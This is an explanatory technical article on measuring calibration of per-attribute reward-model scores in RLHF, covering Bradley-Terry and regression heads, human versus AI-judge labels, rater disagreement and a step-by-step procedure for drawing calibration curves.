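# Calibration curves for the attributes of a reward model: how calibration is measured and whether calibrated scores can be combined

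## What a reward score is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of language models use these scores to choose among candidate responses and to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

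Many reward models return a single number, while others return a score for each attribute of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. An attribute's score is calibrated if it matches people's judgements. For example, over many cases where the model predicts a 70 percent chance that raters will find response A more correct than response B, raters should pick A about 70 percent of the time. A calibration curve checks this by plotting the observed human judgements against the predicted values. If the score is calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal.

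### From a piece of text to a set of scores

Most reward models are built from ordinary language models. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, which replaces a pretrained model's next-word output layer with a linear layer. The model reads the prompt and response joined together, and the linear layer turns the vector of internal activations at the last token into a score for each of its outputs. The part of the layer that produces the score for one attribute is called an attribute head.

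Their model, ArmoRM, has 19 such outputs, which they fitted to ratings from eight datasets. A smaller, much-used example is the model in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which has five heads: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. All the heads share the large network underneath, so adding an attribute takes almost no extra computation, and the main expense is collecting the human judgements.

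Those judgements are either choices between two responses or numerical ratings of one response. The two resulting kinds of head both output a score, but in different units.

### Heads trained on choices

In the first format a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

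$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, which the logistic function converts into the probability that a rater prefers A. A margin of 0 gives 0.50, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95. The margin is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) equates one unit of score difference with about 174 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings.

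Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the rater actually made. With a margin of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and it explains why one might hope for calibration without doing anything further. Suppose that among many similar pairs a share q of raters prefers A, and that the model predicts p for all of them. The average loss is

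$$-q \log p - (1 - q)\log(1 - p)$$

which is smallest at p = q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the preference probabilities would settle at the true rates.

In real data, a given response typically appears in only one comparison (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*). On a single labelled pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network that fits its training pairs too closely ends up with margins that are too large. The formula also constrains how preference rates relate to each other, and people's preferences may not fit that constraint. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88 percent of the time. If raters prefer A to C only 73 percent of the time, no three scores can reproduce all three rates.

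Raters can apply this format to one attribute at a time. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmful response in another, where the workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. A helpfulness score therefore can't substitute for a harmlessness score, even when both come from the same formula and the same kind of network.

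### Heads trained on ratings

In the second format, raters give each response a number. For *HelpSteer2*, at least three people rated every response on each of the five attributes, using a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues then trained the heads by regression, minimising the squared difference between each head's output and the rating.

If three raters give a response 2, 3 and 4 for correctness, the number with the smallest total squared error is their mean, 3. A regression head trained to minimize squared error therefore estimates the average rating a response would receive, and its score is in rating points.

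Ratings and choices each capture information that the other misses. Converting ratings into choices discards how far apart the ratings were. As Wang and colleagues observe in the ArmoRM paper, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings, in turn, miss some of the distinctions annotators make when they compare responses directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

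That study also trained both kinds of model on matched data. On RewardBench, a benchmark that counts how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the five-attribute regression model reached 92.4 percent and the plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5 percent. The gap is small, so the choice of format seems to matter less for ranking responses than for the meaning of the score. Putting a difference of one rating point into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability that there is no particular reason to trust, because that difference is not equivalent to a margin of 1.

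Some models output both log-odds and rating points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a single Bradley-Terry head and several regression heads together on one shared network. One of their variants averages the log-odds from the Bradley-Terry head with the rating points from the regression heads.

### Why a raw score of 2.3 has no meaning alone

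Take two responses to one prompt with Bradley-Terry scores of 2.3 and 1.3. The margin is 1 and the preference probability is 0.73. Now add 100 to both. The scores are 102.3 and 101.3, the margin is still 1, the probability is still 0.73, and the training loss has not moved. In symbols, for any constant c,

$$(r(A) + c) - (r(B) + c) = r(A) - r(B)$$

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues write this as r′ = r + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt x, and r and r′ are equivalent under the Bradley-Terry model. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. The training data don't fix the zero point for each prompt, so it depends on the network's starting weights and how training proceeds. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts would tie the zero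 points together. Sun and colleagues experimented with such comparisons and see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, though that remains the usual practice.

Scaling the scores, unlike adding a constant to all of them, changes the predicted probabilities. If every score doubles, a margin of 1 becomes 2 and the predicted probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Human choices can therefore test the differences between a Bradley-Terry head's scores, but not the level of any one score.

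Regression heads don't have this problem, because the rating scale fixes the zero. On a scale from 0 to 4, a predicted correctness of 2.3 is a little above the middle for any prompt. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage of their approach, and claim that a response with a regression score of 4 is better than a response to another prompt with a score of 2. That claim depends on raters using the scale in the same way for different kinds of prompts, such as a poem and a tax question, which regression cannot guarantee.

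### Two definitions of calibration

Since the two kinds of head predict different things, each needs its own definition. For a head trained on choices, calibration means that for every value p,

$$P(A \text{ preferred} \mid \text{predicted } p) = p$$

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition as the two-item case of a general theory of calibration for rankings. Suppose 200 pairs not used in training all have a margin close to 1 on the correctness head. The predicted probability that A is more correct is then 0.73, so if the head is calibrated, raters should find A more correct in about 146 of the pairs. If they do so in only 124, the observed rate is 0.62, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.49, and the head is overconfident at that point.

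The counterpart for a head trained on ratings is that for every score s,

$$E[\text{rating} \mid \text{score } s] = s$$

where E stands for the average. Take 50 responses to which the correctness head gives about 3.2. The individual ratings will scatter over 2s, 3s and 4s, and that is no fault. Calibration asks only that they average 3.2. If they average 2.7, the head is half a point too generous in that region, and it may still be accurate for responses that it scores near 1.

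Both definitions group cases by the model's prediction, because no one can check a probability of 0.73 against a single pair that one person judged once. Calibration is therefore a property of averages. A head can be calibrated over a large set of pairs and still be wrong about most of them individually, as long as its errors cancel among pairs with the same prediction.

### Calibration and discrimination

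Discrimination is how well scores separate better responses from worse ones, whatever scale the scores are on. Accuracy on RewardBench measures discrimination. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, treats accuracy and calibration as complementary. A reward model can have either one without the other.

A head can rank responses perfectly and still predict the wrong probabilities. Doubling every score from a Bradley-Terry head whose scores are exactly right changes neither the order of the responses nor the accuracy, but where raters prefer response A 73 percent of the time, the head now predicts 88 percent. Similarly, a regression head whose predictions are all one point above the true average ratings ranks the responses correctly but is miscalibrated.

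Conversely, a head can be calibrated and useless. If it gives every response the same score, every preference probability is 0.5, which is calibrated when the two responses appear in random order, because raters then prefer the first one half the time. For ratings, a head can do the same by always returning the average. The mean helpfulness rating in *HelpSteer2* is 2.87, so a head that returned 2.87 for every response would satisfy the second definition exactly on that data. This matters most for attributes on which responses hardly differ. Coherence in the same data averages 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so a coherence head could keep its scores very near the mean and show a small error, but give a developer almost no information about which response is more coherent.

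In practice, calibration and accuracy are loosely related. Thies and colleagues studied reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model gives the best of four responses the highest score. They converted the scores to probabilities and computed the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between predicted and observed values. Models with a low ECE also tended to be accurate. The link was strongest for the overall leaderboard score and weakest in the categories for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small mistake there ruins the whole answer. This test measures calibration against the benchmark's own label for the best response, not directly against how often people prefer one response to another.

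A change in training can also improve a reward model's ranking while making its probabilities less accurate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes a loss that multiplies each pair's contribution by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Among the models that Wang and colleagues trained on choices from scratch, this loss gave the best ranking, 92.7 percent against 91.5 for the plain loss. But the weighting can distort the probabilities. Suppose that raters find A much better in half of a group of similar pairs and B slightly better in the other half. The true rate at which they prefer A is 0.5, but the weighted loss is smallest when the model gives A a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

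When a single score is used to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues argue that calibration is therefore unnecessary for a reward model meant to pick good responses, which only needs to learn the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scale that keeps the order. But correct order is not enough when several attribute scores are added. Stretching the correctness scores while leaving the verbosity scores alone can change which response has the highest total, even if each attribute still ranks the responses correctly.

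### Other things that go by the name of reward calibration

Thies and colleagues note that "calibration" has several senses in the RLHF literature. A search for "reward calibration" turns up at least the following, most of which have little to do with the definitions above.

- A language model's stated confidence in its own answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, whose subtitle is "Reward Calibration in RLHF", ask models to follow an answer with a confidence from 0 to 10 and compare it with how often the answer is right. Reward models enter as a cause of the trouble. When the researchers attached a high or a low confidence to the same response, the reward models they tested, ArmoRM among them, favoured the high one whether the response was good or bad.
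- A response's quantile among responses to the same prompt. Here 0.9 means that the response outscores nine in ten of the alternatives. This removes the arbitrary zero point, but no human judgement enters the calculation, so a correct quantile can go with a wrong preference probability.
- Agreement with leaderboard win rates. The aim is for the reward model to rate whole language models against each other as a public leaderboard does, which leaves the probabilities for individual pairs of responses unchecked.
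- Agreement between a group of reward models and a group of people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the share of reward models in an ensemble that score A above B should equal the share of annotators who prefer A. This is close to the first definition above, except that the probability comes from counting votes and not from a margin.

Some papers use "calibration" slightly differently. *RewardUQ* extends it to upper and lower bounds on a preference probability, and *HelpSteer2* applies it to raters, saying that they give "more calibrated" scores when they rate two responses to a prompt one after the other.

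### Why each attribute needs its own curve

A single curve for the whole reward model can hide errors of opposite sign because they cancel when averaged, though it would be less work. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with two weather forecasts that both give rain a probability of 0.3 but differ on sun and snow. It rains 20 percent of the time after the first forecast and 40 percent after the second. When the two are pooled in equal numbers, it rains 30 percent of the time, so the probability of rain looks calibrated even though both forecasts had it wrong.

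Errors in different attributes can cancel in the same way. Suppose a correctness head and a verbosity head each predict 0.75 for 1,000 pairs. Raters agree with the correctness head in 650 of its pairs and with the verbosity head in 850. The correctness head is overconfident by ten percentage points, and the verbosity head is underconfident by the same amount. Across both heads, raters agree in 1,500 of 2,000 cases, or 0.75, so the overall curve is on the diagonal at that point. Someone who relied on the correctness score would be using probabilities that are too extreme, and couldn't tell from the overall curve.

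Checking calibration only on a general judgement of quality can miss faults in individual attributes. In *HelpSteer2*, ratings of correctness correlate with ratings of helpfulness at 0.94, while ratings of verbosity correlate with them at only 0.06. A curve that compares predicted with actual helpfulness would therefore reveal almost nothing about a fault in the verbosity head.

Bai and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their reward models against the score margin, alongside the accuracy predicted by the Bradley-Terry model. The model trained and tested on helpfulness alone matched the prediction very closely, while the model trained and tested on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The second curve pools both kinds of comparison, so it cannot show whether the underconfidence came from judgements of harm, helpfulness, or both. A developer who wanted to correct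 it would need separate curves to know which scores to scale up.

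## Choosing the human judgements each attribute is checked against

A calibration curve treats the human labels as the truth, so errors in the labels look like errors in the reward model. Random rating errors do little harm because they average out over enough similar responses. Errors that raters share remain however many people the developer hires. For example, if most people overrate the correctness of confident answers by half a point, a head that tracks real correctness will look half a point too harsh on those answers.

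Before plotting a calibration curve, a developer must decide whether to collect choices or ratings, what to ask about, whether people or an AI model should answer, and how many raters each response needs. *HelpSteer2* is a good running example because it documents most of these decisions.

### How the HelpSteer2 ratings came about

Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI to rate two responses to each prompt on the five attributes. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. In total, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts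 with two rated responses each.

They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It counts a disagreement between 0 and 4 as sixteen times as bad as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | First ratings | After clearer guidelines, checks and keeping the closest three | After dropping disputed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
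| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Agreement between annotators is much higher for helpfulness and correctness than for coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last filter used only the helpfulness ratings, so it barely improved agreement on complexity or verbosity. Coherence probably has a low kappa partly because nearly every response is coherent. When the real differences between responses are small, even minor disagreements lower kappa.

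Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions, and some came from discarding disagreement. Discarding disagreement is a problem for a calibration test. Suppose five people rate a response 0, 1, 4, 4 and 4. Their average is 2.6, but the three closest ratings average 4. A head that predicts 2.6 matches the average rating, but the filtered label makes it look 1.4 points too low. Filtering may well give a better training signal, but someone who wants to know how a typical user would rate a response should test against the unfiltered ratings.

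The choice of prompts also limits which scores can be checked against the labels. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because they did not expect the annotators to be competent in either. A correctness curve drawn from this data therefore cannot be used to assess the head's scores for programming answers.

### Choices or ratings

The safest rule is to collect judgements in the format the head predicts, which means ratings for a regression head and choices between responses for a Bradley-Terry head. *HelpSteer2* has ratings for every attribute, which suits regression heads. It has no choices about correctness for checking a Bradley-Terry correctness head, since the choices that Wang and colleagues added in *HelpSteer2-Preference* are about which response is better overall.

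A developer could turn the correctness ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated response as the winner, but this gives no winner when the ratings are equal, even though annotators often prefer one of the two responses. Leaving out these pairs removes many of the close calls, where a prediction near 0.5 should be right. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that choices derived from ratings were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

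Direct choices between two responses may depend on the order in which the responses are shown. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* picked one of six options, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better, and could not call a tie unless neither response was valid. They preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favour the response they read last. Showing each pair in both orders, to different people, would distinguish these explanations and prevent a preference for the last response from shifting the curve.

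### Labels for the attribute or for overall preference

Overall preferences are much easier to find than judgements of a single attribute, but checking a verbosity head against them would make it look badly calibrated even if it were accurate. Verbosity and helpfulness are nearly uncorrelated in *HelpSteer2*. If a verbosity head correctly predicts a 90 percent chance that response A is the wordier one, raters asked which response is better might still choose A only about half the time. The resulting calibration curve would be nearly flat and show a large error.

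*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides attributes into evaluative and descriptive ones. Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are evaluative, since a good answer should score as high as possible on them. Complexity and verbosity are descriptive. A model should predict them accurately, but there is no general reason to raise or lower them, because a child's question and a legal query call for different amounts of detail.

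Wang and colleagues treat the attributes in much the same way, without using these terms. Their formula for a response's overall goodness leaves out complexity and verbosity. When they trained language models to write responses with chosen attribute values, they aimed for 4 on the three evaluative attributes and 2 on the descriptive ones, which worked better than aiming for 4 on all the attributes.

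The question's wording has to follow this distinction. For verbosity, raters should say which response is wordier, or how wordy each one is. If they say which response has the better length, they are judging a different, evaluative attribute, and we shouldn't expect a calibrated verbosity head to match their answers.

Overall preference is a poor substitute even for some evaluative attributes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten kinds of error in the same responses. In a regression of the overall ratings on these errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the material in the request lowered it much less. A correctness head that passes a check against overall quality could therefore still miss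 many factual errors, because the raters gave those errors little weight.

### When an overall impression colours every attribute

A rater who likes a response may score it higher on every attribute, even when asked about each one separately. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike in 1920 and gives the usual definition as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

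Labels can be correlated without a halo effect. Much of the close correlation between correctness and helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* must reflect a real relationship, because a wrong answer is usually less helpful. The same annotators rated all five attributes of a response, so we can't tell from the data how much of the correlation comes from their general impression. Measuring the halo effect requires cases where one attribute changes and another should stay the same.

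In their attention checks, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Such a response deserved low marks for relevance, but its facts were no less true, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts in absolute terms. Annotators still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses, but not more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. The halo effect seems to affect mainly the attributes that take effort to check, where a rater is most likely to fall back on a general impression.

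The style of a response can have a similar effect. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked a sample of 300 responses for each type of error themselves. They admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the response was assertive. Hiring more raters cannot fix an error that raters share, and agreement statistics would not reveal it, because raters misled by the same confident tone agree with each other.

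AI judges also show halo effects, though possibly weaker ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares AI judges with trained human raters who scored essays on several traits. It reports residual halo, the correlation that remains between a rater's trait scores after a statistical model accounts for each essay's quality.

On one set of essays, the residual halo was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters and 0.19 for the median judge. On another set, it was 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans and 0.37 for the median judge. An earlier comparison in the same study, which did not score judges and humans on the same traits within one fitted model, had found larger halos in the judges than in the humans, so the size of a halo evidently depends a lot on how it is computed.

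Judging one attribute at a time should help. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output, and found that later scores shifted towards earlier ones enough to make the scoring worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) accordingly has its AI judges assess one criterion per request in its main runs. The equivalent with human raters is to have a different group rate each attribute. This costs more and can't remove the effect of a confident tone, but it keeps a rater's answer on one attribute from influencing the next.

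If the halo effect stays in the labels, the correctness curve partly measures how well the head predicts whether people like a response. The halo effect also makes the errors of different heads correlated, which matters when their scores are added.

### People or an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare responses. It is much cheaper than a panel of people and can label as many responses as a curve needs. A curve built from its labels measures calibration to the judge rather than to people.

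Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict the scores that an AI judge, GPT-5.4, will give its answers. The model writes an answer and then predicts a score from 0 to 9 for each of the five *HelpSteer2* attributes. With a few examples in the prompt and no further training, Qwen3-4B-Base already did far better than chance. The researchers then alternated reinforcement learning, which rewarded both good answers and accurate predictions, with supervised training on the judge's actual scores, which adjusted only the predictions. This raised what they call calibration from 0.517 to 0.609 on the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, using about 160 distinct examples. The gains persisted when other AI judges scored the answers.

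Their calibration score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{9}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where the exponent γ is greater than 1 and makes large errors count for more. It measures how close each prediction is to the judge's score, and so it mixes calibration with discrimination. A model whose predictions are always exactly one point too high has a mean absolute error of 1 and gets a fairly good score, although it is miscalibrated everywhere. A model that always predicts the judge's average is calibrated in the sense used here, but it gets a poor score if the judge's ratings vary widely. An improvement from 0.517 to 0.609 could therefore come from either source.

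Even a perfect curve against the judge would leave open whether people agree with the judge. Write J for the judge's rating of a response and H for the average human rating. If a head is calibrated to the judge, then E[J | s] = s, and

$$E[H \mid s] = s + E[H - J \mid s]$$

So at each score, the head's error against people equals the average difference between human scores and the judge's scores for the responses with that score. Zhang and colleagues took their attributes from *HelpSteer2* but their target scores from GPT-5.4, so their results do not measure this difference. Agreement with other AI judges is weak evidence that the difference is small, because the judges may share biases.

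Human and AI judgements can differ widely. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people and AI judges used a five-point scale to compare personalised responses with ordinary ones. The human average was 3.18, while the judge Llama-3.3-70B averaged 4.02, and the rank correlation between them was 0.38. A head calibrated to that judge would overstate human ratings by 0.84 points on average. In the same study, people judged facts about a user relevant to a given prompt about 20 percent of the time, while AI judges did so 40 to 60 percent of the time.

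How well an AI judge can replace people also varies by attribute. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that AI judges' ratings correlated more closely with human ratings on attributes where the humans agreed more with each other. This is partly because nearly all the ratings on some attributes, such as conciseness, fall into the same category, which leaves little variation to correlate. A judge that does well on correctness should still be checked against human ratings on verbosity.

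Having people review the judge's labels can bias their own labels towards the judge's, which makes them a poor check on it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Those who saw an AI model's suggestions worked no faster, felt more confident, and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the resulting labels to evaluate a model, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. It would be safer to have people label a random sample of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. The developer could then use that sample to estimate E[H − J | s] and see whether the judge is good enough for the attribute.

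### One rater or several

If 70 percent of people would prefer A to B on some attribute, the right prediction is 0.7, and a head that predicts 1 is wrong even though A is the more popular response. Many datasets are built by asking several people and keeping only the majority's choice, which hides this error.

Labelling pairs by majority vote can make an accurate head look underconfident on a calibration curve. Take a large group of pairs like this one, for which a head correctly predicts 0.7. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, the label is A 70 percent of the time and the point lies on the diagonal. With a majority vote of three people, the label is A 78 percent of the time. With five people it is 84 percent, and with 25 it is 98 percent, so the head looks more underconfident as the developer adds raters. Keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree distorts the curve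 more than a majority vote of three does, because the label is then A 93 percent of the time.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* filters its labels in a related way. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest judgements for each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two raters find response 1 slightly better and the third finds response 2 slightly better, the average rounds to zero. Pairs that rounded to zero made up 22 percent of the samples, and the researchers excluded them from training because they considered the labels low-confidence. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878 after all the filtering. The excluded pairs are some of the most informative for a calibration curve, because a prediction of 0.6 can only be checked against pairs that raters disagree on.

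The remedy is to keep every vote as a separate label, or to use the share of votes as the label. One vote per pair is then enough for an unbiased curve, but not enough to interpret it fully. An observed rate of 0.7 could mean that people split 70 to 30 on every pair, or that they all agree on A in 70 percent of the pairs and on B in the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires several votes on the same pair. In the second case, a better reward model could predict nearly every vote.

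*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough data of this kind, with 25 independent judgements for each item on open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". Annotators often disagreed about which of two good responses was better. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the annotators, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. A calibration curve that leaves out such responses would therefore probably make the reward model look better calibrated than it is.

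### Matching the split with a set of reward functions

Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to reproduce the disagreement itself, using the voting ensemble described earlier. If p̂ is the weighted share of its reward functions that score A higher, and p* is the share of people who prefer A, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

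$$E\left[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

with the average taken over prompts and pairs of responses. This is stricter than the definition of calibration for a single head. A head that always predicts 0.5 can meet that definition, but it fails this test unless people really do split evenly on each pair.

One reward function per person would satisfy the condition, but the ensemble would be impractically large. The main theorem shows that about 1/ε reward functions are enough, however many people there are. In a simple version of the argument, we pick k people at random and use their preferences as the ensemble. For any pair, the share of the k who prefer A has variance p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one choice of k people must have an error no larger than this average. For an ε of 0.01, which is a typical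 error of ten percentage points, 25 reward functions are enough.

The theorem only guarantees that a small ensemble exists. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, so they build the ensemble greedily. They train the first reward model on the vote shares, train each later model on the remaining error, and readjust the weights after adding each model.

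They tested this on four datasets, including *HelpSteer2*, with eight reward models per dataset. They compared ensembles of these models with the best possible single reward function that votes for one response in every pair. Where people split 70 to 30, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.3², or 0.09. On pairs from prompts not used in training, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than the best such function, and the gains tapered off at about six models. The votes in one dataset, PersonalLLM, come from model-based scores, not from people.

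That baseline is a weak one for judging whether calibration needs an ensemble, because a single Bradley-Terry head can output 0.7 and so is not subject to the limit. An ensemble can represent patterns that no single set of scores can produce. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73 percent of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula rules out. Two reward functions reproduce this pattern exactly if one ranks the responses A, B, C with a weight of 0.73 and the other ranks them C, B, A with a weight of 0.27. The two functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinions produce the same vote shares.

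Halpern and colleagues also show why small panels make a good model look bad. With n raters per pair, the observed vote share differs by chance from the true share, p*, which adds p*(1 − p*)/n to the measured squared error. With three raters and a true share of 0.7, a model that predicts exactly 0.7 would still show an error of 0.07. The addition is the same for every model tested on the same pairs and votes, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does make the measured error larger than the model's own.

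### Correcting for individual raters

Raters also differ in how they use a scale. One person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80 for the same response. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate correction for each rater. If r is the reward model's score for a response, the model predicts that rater j will give it

$$s = a_j r + b_j$$

plus random noise. The offset b_j captures how generous the rater is, and the slope a_j how strongly the rater's scores respond to a difference in reward.

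Many raters give only a handful of ratings, so a line fitted to one person's data can be badly off. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, therefore pulls each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where τ² is how much the true values vary between raters and V_j is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Raj's figures allow a rough example. The offsets have a variance of about 116, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With 6 ratings, V_j for the offset is about 23.5²/6, or 92, and the weight is 0.56. A rater who seems 20 points more generous than average gets a correction of 11 points. After 50 ratings, the weight is 0.91 and the correction is 18 points.

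Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated responses from 0 to 100. The test used 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each, and Raj measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) on ratings held out from the fitting.

| Correction | RMSE, in rating points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line per rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

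Shrinkage reduces the error by 8.58 percent compared with fitting one line for all raters. The improvement falls to 7.55 percent when the test uses each rater's later ratings, and to 5.88 percent when it uses whole conversations held out from the fitting.

Most of the improvement comes from learning how generous each rater is. Correcting only these offsets gives a 7.46 percent improvement, but Raj found that this part remains even after shuffling the rewards so that they carry no information, so it is weak evidence of the reward model's quality. The correction also increased the error for 28.1 percent of raters. It pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, and if those people come disproportionately from minority groups, their views are diluted the most. Demographic data could not replace the individual corrections. Of six characteristics that Raj tested, only gender had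 a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2 percent of their variation.

The practical obstacle for a developer drawing attribute curves is that the data must record who gave each rating, which *HelpSteer2* does not release. Raj's experiments on this dataset instead treat the five attributes as five raters, each with its own offset and slope. They test whether correcting each attribute separately helps, but they do not test differences between people.

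When Raj trained heads on coherence ratings, the corrections had mixed results. They reduced the coherence error by 42 percent with Phi-3-medium as the base model. With Mistral-Small they reduced it by 20 percent, but that figure comes from a single run and is too uncertain to count as a success. The error grew by 171 percent with Llama-3-8B and by 110 percent with Yi-1.5-34B. In these two failures, the head gave nearly the same score to every response, which leaves little variation to fit a slope to. Raj treats this as an observed pattern, not an established cause.

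A control experiment also makes the successful result harder to interpret. Raj trained heads on verbosity alone and then corrected the coherence outputs, which had received no training. The coherence error fell by 42 to 43 percent with all four base models. Such similar gains from untrained outputs suggest that most of the benefit comes from giving coherence its own offset, since coherence ratings average 3.64 and verbosity ratings only 2.00. The corrections increased the error of the trained verbosity outputs with every base model.

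## Building a calibration curve for one attribute

Once the human judgements have been collected, drawing the curve is mostly routine, but one step is easy to get badly wrong. The procedure below is for a head trained on choices.

1. Set aside pairs of responses that played no part in training, each with a human choice on the attribute in question.
2. Score both responses with the attribute head and subtract to get the margin.
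3. Convert the margin into a preference probability with the logistic function.
4. Enter each pair in both orders. If the rater chose A and the head gave A a probability of 0.8, record one row with a prediction of 0.8 and an outcome of 1, and another row, for B, with a prediction of 0.2 and an outcome of 0.
5. Sort the rows into bins by prediction.
6. For each bin, plot the share of outcomes that equal 1 against the mean prediction.
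7. Put an interval around each point.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for every other attribute, on the same pairs.

In the first step, the data should be split by prompt. If pairs from the same prompt are in both the training and test data, the head may already have learned from one of the test responses. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, sets the same condition for insurance premiums, which actuaries should check against policies that were not used to set the prices.

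Filters on the test pairs also limit what the curve covers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a comparison of preference datasets, left out examples longer than 512 tokens, and *RewardUQ* limited the prompt and response together to 2,048 tokens. A verbosity curve built from the remaining pairs does not cover the longest responses, which may be the ones a developer most wants to check.

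In step 6, the mean prediction is better than the midpoint of the bin. Most of a confident head's predictions in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, might be near 0.99. If raters agree with them 99 percent of the time, plotting the point at 0.95 would show a false gap of four percentage points.

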